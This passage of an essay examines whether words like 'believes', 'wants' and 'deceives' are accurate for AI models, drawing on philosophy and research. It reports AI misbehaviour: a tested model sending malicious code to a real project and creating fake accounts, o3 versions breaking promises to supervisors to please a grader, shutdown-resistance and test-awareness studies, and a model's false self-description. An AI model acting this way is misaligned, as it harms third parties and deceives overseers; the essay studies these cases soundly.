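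In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, the privacy group EPIC objects to writing that presents the model as the one who acts, such as the headline "Anthropic's New AI Model Shows Ability to Deceive and Blackmail". EPIC argues that such headlines suggest that the software behaves intentionally or has agency.

A writer following the First Monday advice might instead write: "The institute ran the company's model with internet access on and safeguards off. The software generated and ran commands that sent malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts." This version has the advantage of identifying who ran the test and who made the model, and it includes two test conditions that a headline about a rogue AI would probably omit.

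But this account doesn't show that nobody chose that target. A reader could think that the institute's staff picked the project and used the model to attack it. A stricter application of the advice to make people the subject would make this worse, because "the institute used the model to attack a software project" gives the staff an intention they did not have. The writer can fix the account by adding "no one at the institute had selected this project", which uses no human term for the model. The plain vocabulary can therefore express the fact, but the substitution rules don't prompt a writer to include it, whereas "the model attacked a real project" at least suggests it.

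The missing fact also matters for accountability. If staff had chosen the project, they would be responsible for an attack. Since they had not, accountability depends on whether they and the company took enough care with a system that could reach a real target nobody had given it. An account that leaves out this fact names the right organizations but gives a false impression of what they did.

Moral words are harder to replace. If the company later called the fake accounts a form of dishonesty, Bender and Inie would object that "lied" and similar words imply an intent to communicate. But "false output" would also describe a wrong date in a history essay. "Output that misrepresented who was behind the accounts, in a way that advanced the attack" distinguishes the two cases without attributing a state of mind to the model. However, it is long, and it leaves out whatever "dishonesty" might help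 a reader predict about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

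## The reply that agentive language is accurate or predicts behaviour

Inie and colleagues write that there are many good arguments against describing AI systems in human terms and "not many good arguments for doing so". Philosophers and AI researchers have developed two. One is that words such as "believes" and "wants" help people predict what a system will do, and the other is that such words can be true of software. Both arguments address the general position, not the 2024 paper in particular. Defenders of either one also have to answer Bender's argument that mental words are false of language models.

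### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. (NLU is natural language understanding.) They call the observable side of language its form, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents speakers can use them to convey, and understanding as the process of getting from an expression to its intent. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a real window, which is not part of the sentence. A text-prediction system trains on many expressions but never observes the intents behind them, so Bender and Koller conclude that more text would not help it understand.

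They illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers, A and B. The octopus knows no English but is very good at statistics, so it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can send "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world.

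Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They allow that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. Developers now train language models on images, and on coding tasks in which software runs the model's code and scores the result. The 2020 argument therefore does not rule out that these models understand, but it gives no reason to think they do.

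The octopus argument is also about meaning, not goals. The octopus understands no English, yet it feels lonely and deceives A to get company. A reader can accept the story and still say that the octopus wants something. So even if "the model understands the request" is false, one would need a separate argument to show that "the model is trying to pass the test" is false too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kind. Anyone who thinks that models do have such intentions will reject the second premise, so the dispute depends on what it takes to have an intention.

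### Useful words

John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence", defended mental words on practical grounds in his 1979 essay "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines". He thought it legitimate to say that a machine believes something if the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. His simplest example was a thermostat, which one could describe as believing that the room is too cold. He accepted that nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat. McDermott's wishful mnemonics would fail McCarthy's test, since a programmer chooses such a name before the program has done anything to justify it.

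The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. The predictor treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. Dennett called predicting from physical laws and the thing's construction the physical stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two on examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. With a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. But a mechanical description of the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would be mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and rules out most of the moves a beginner would make.

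Researchers who study how models make decisions use such words for a more specific purpose. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) describes a speaker who was using language models' reported beliefs and their medical decisions to infer what the models valued. An audience member objected to the word "beliefs". The speaker replied that beliefs help with the inference, and that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. The first point is stronger than the second, because choices alone rarely reveal values. For example, a doctor who orders a test may think the disease is likely, or may think it unlikely but dread missing it. An analyst needs some estimate of probability to tell these apart, though the term "stated probability" would work as well as "belief".

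### Words that could be true

Showing that agentive language is useful doesn't answer the objection that it is false, because a false description can still predict well. Interpretationists reply that to have beliefs and desires is just to behave in ways that attributing them predicts well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's 1981 claim that any system this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Dennett argued that such beliefs are not just a matter of the observer's interpretation, because a pattern in data is real if someone can describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. On this view, if "it wants to win" compresses thousands of moves into a few words, the wanting is a real pattern in those moves.

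Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman call their version "objective interpretationism". In a comment on the newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs with tectonic plates. Plates are real, he says, as long as the best geological theory includes them, and it includes them because they help explain what geologists observe. The data of psychology are behaviour, so beliefs exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them. The newsletter's author was not sure the comparison works, because geologists infer that plates really exist and cause things, whereas Goldstein's theory does not require structured representations inside the system.

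Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer language models' use of new names as evidence that they have beliefs. A model can invent a name for something new, such as a character in a story it is generating, and go on using the name for that character. No earlier writer used the name that way, so its reference is hard to explain if the model is a sort of photocopier, whose text means something only because people wrote the originals. Lederman and Mahowald think this behaviour is easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model than by describing how it works. They argue that someone who gives interpretationism some credence, and agrees that this behaviour would be evidence of beliefs if the theory were true, should become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs.

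Representationalists require more than predictable behaviour. They hold that a belief needs an internal state that represents the world and plays the right part in producing action. Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein considered both theories in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) and found the evidence on action inconclusive. They point out that a model could have internal states that represent the world but behave in too disorganized a way to have beliefs and desires.

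Interpretationism is stricter than it may seem. It counts "the model wants X" as true only when that description predicts the model's behaviour well, and somebody has to check this in each case.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues propose a way to check. A device hypothesis says which output follows each input. An agent hypothesis names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the actions that best serve it, with some allowance for mistakes. The observer then compares how well each hypothesis predicts what the system did:

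posterior odds = prior odds × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)

The prior odds measure how plausible the agent hypothesis seemed before the observations, and Orseau and colleagues set them at even. The fraction is a Bayes factor, like the ones in Hou and colleagues' study. In the simulation, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in the square ahead, for example by following walls. An agent heads for one of the balloons and may occasionally switch to another.

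An invented example shows the arithmetic. A robot starts in ten rooms with different layouts and reaches the charging point in nine of them. The agent hypothesis is that the robot is trying to get there, and gives each success a probability of 0.9. The device hypothesis is that the robot follows walls, which would bring it to the charging point half the time. The ratio is:

(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.5⁹ × 0.5) ≈ 40

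An observer who began with even odds on the agent hypothesis would now give it a probability of about 98%, while one who began at 100 to 1 against would give it only 28%.

Then someone notices that most of the charging points have a lamp above them. A device that turns towards the brightest light might reach the charging point with a probability of 0.8. The ratio falls to about 1.4 when the agent hypothesis is compared with this device, and the first observer's 98% becomes 59%. The robot's behaviour hasn't changed, but the earlier figure depended on comparing the agent hypothesis with a poor rival. Moving the lamps away from the charging points would separate the two hypotheses much faster than testing the robot in more rooms of the same kind.

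If a "device" can be any program, the evidence for agency cannot grow without limit. One such program computes the best route to the goal and follows it, so it predicts the robot's movements exactly as well as the agent hypothesis does. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by only a limited amount. The two sides then agree about what the robot will do, though the agent hypothesis describes it more briefly.

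The test also provides no evidence about consciousness. Neither hypothesis involves experience, so the ratio would be the same whether or not the robot felt anything.

### An experiment with a model's beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at the safety organization Apollo Research and at OpenAI, studied models that had gone through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and high-scoring outputs become more likely. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers want.

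They did so by training copies of a model on thousands of made-up news articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so that a copy could not simply imitate what it had read. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

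They ran this on unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

An explanation in terms of beliefs and desires predicts the direction of these differences. If the model wants the grader's approval, changing what it believes the grader approves of should change what it does. The cruder explanation that a model does more of whatever its training documents discuss would not predict the gap, because both copies were trained on documents about honesty and finishing tasks, with only the names attached to the preferences swapped.

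Højmark and colleagues also checked that the method doesn't always point to the grader. They trained three versions of another model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They concede that differences between the sets of documents could still have favoured one party.

One could report the same result without mental words: "After further training on documents stating that the grader rewards task completion, the model's outputs contradicted an earlier commitment in 87% of runs." Højmark and colleagues come close to this when they define reward-seeking as how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, and they leave open whether it seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The mental words were useful earlier, for working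 out what to vary. One could design this experiment while thinking only of inputs and outputs, but it is much easier to start by asking what the model believes and whom it is trying to please.

### Reasoning about a character

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a case for reasoning about AI assistants in human terms. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) distinguish a language model from the character it portrays. A model trained to continue all kinds of text has to predict what many different people and fictional characters would say. Developers then refine one of these characters, the "Assistant", by training the model further on dialogues between the Assistant and a user. Marks and colleagues consider it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the language model itself, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a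 character in a novel.

When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people, although code and violence have no obvious connection. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would slip security flaws into someone's code. A malicious person might, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. The same reasoning fits the finding that the wider change doesn't occur if the user's request explicitly asks for insecure code. They compare this with a child who learns to be a bully when praised for bullying, but learns to act when praised for playing a bully on stage.

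Since these results came before the theory, they show that human terms can explain surprising findings, which is easier than predicting them. But the theory also predicts that training a model to say it doesn't know its hidden instructions, rather than that it can't reveal them, will make it more willing to lie in general.

Some model behaviour is hard to explain as that of a human-like character. Models have output the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and one model's reasoning contained the conclusion that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, but its answer began with the statement that it was incorrect. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the limits of the language model, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water might write a scientist who gets it wrong. That is plausible, but a theory that attributes human-like behaviour to the character and all other behaviour to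 the language model will be hard to refute. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains.

The character's statements also can't be assumed to be true. A Claude model running a vending-machine business once told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. This was false, although the theory explains why a model would say it.

### Where human terms lead researchers astray

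*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, draws a warning from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that trainers had been cueing Nim without realizing it, and he suggested that the animals produced strings of signs until they got food or tickles. This was a better device hypothesis, in the terms of the robot example.

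Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, repeats some of these mistakes. In several studies, researchers gave a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut down, and reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might be just as inconsistent, and nobody would find that sinister. In another study, models could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use, and the researchers concluded that models often know when they are being tested. Summerfield and colleagues compare this conclusion to saying that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones.

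They accept that inferring something like an intention from behaviour may be reasonable, but object that many of the studies use particular mental words that their findings don't support. Højmark and colleagues' experiment, published a year later, meets much of this criticism because it compares opposite conditions and tests the method on models whose aims the researchers had chosen.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor, but draw nearly the opposite lesson from Anthropic's. An actor who plays a gangster will threaten people on stage, but the audience learns nothing from this about how the actor behaves at home. Marks and colleagues would reply that the model plays the Assistant almost every time anyone uses it, so it is useful to know the part. The disagreement is largely about how stable the character is across settings, which experiments can measure. Goldstein,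 in his comment on pauldfr, suggests a third view, that each conversation is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. On that view, "Claude wants" is too general as a claim about Claude overall, though it may be true within a given conversation.

Dung and Thormann (2026) argue that the difference between an AI playing a deceiver and being one matters for assessing risk. The difference affects predictions of the AI's later behaviour, because an AI playing a role may stop deceiving when the context changes. It matters less to someone who has already acted on a false answer.

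Another criticism is that human terms limit what researchers think of trying. Murray Shanahan's well-known *Talking About Large Language Models* warns against such language and calls for more technical precision and new metaphors. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) build on it in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*. They estimate that the share of abstracts on language models with at least one sentence describing a system in human terms rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. Their program scores a sentence by whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of the system's name. Because one such sentence is enough for an abstract to count, some of the rise could be due to abstracts getting longer.

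Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned with assumptions than with words. One is that models should reason in human language, when they may do better by passing numerical states from one step to the next. Another is that exams written for people are good tests of models. These exams can miss errors that no human examiner would think to look for, such as a model doing worse on a task because it was rare in the training data. A third is that people should interact with models as they would with another person, although structured instructions often get better results than conversation.

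These examples show that comparing AI to humans can lead researchers to overlook good ideas, but they don't show that changing the words would help researchers find them. A researcher who says "output" instead of "answer" may still test the model with a bar exam. Ibrahim and Cheng do not call for immediate changes in terminology, and they credit human comparisons with some advances. They also cite Inie and colleagues' paper as evidence that seeing AI as human-like is linked to trusting it too much, although its experiment found no overall effect of wording on trust.

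### What predicts for experts can mislead others

Like "learning", a term such as "reward-seeking" can be useful to specialists and still mislead other readers. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and they tested it mainly on coding tasks. A newspaper reader who learns that "OpenAI's model breaks promises to please its grader" does not have these limits in mind and may picture a person who breaks promises to please a boss. The reader may then assume that the model is like such a person in other ways, for example that it could feel guilty or hold a grudge, which the experiment does not support.

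Specialists can mislead themselves as well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, warns that experts who use intentional language can assume the understanding or agency in dispute. It recommends describing specific capacities instead. In 2020, Bender and Koller made the milder demand that researchers define words like "comprehension" when using them as technical terms.

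The public may draw the wrong conclusions in practice, but Hou and colleagues' results give no sign of a large immediate effect on general opinions about AI. Nobody in that study, however, read about an experiment like the one on o3, where a mental word expresses a precise claim that readers could easily overgeneralize. A reporter could guard against this and still say that the model broke a promise by stating the conditions that made the difference: "An unreleased version of o3 broke a promise in 87% of runs after training on documents that said its grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% after training on documents that said the grader rewarded honesty."
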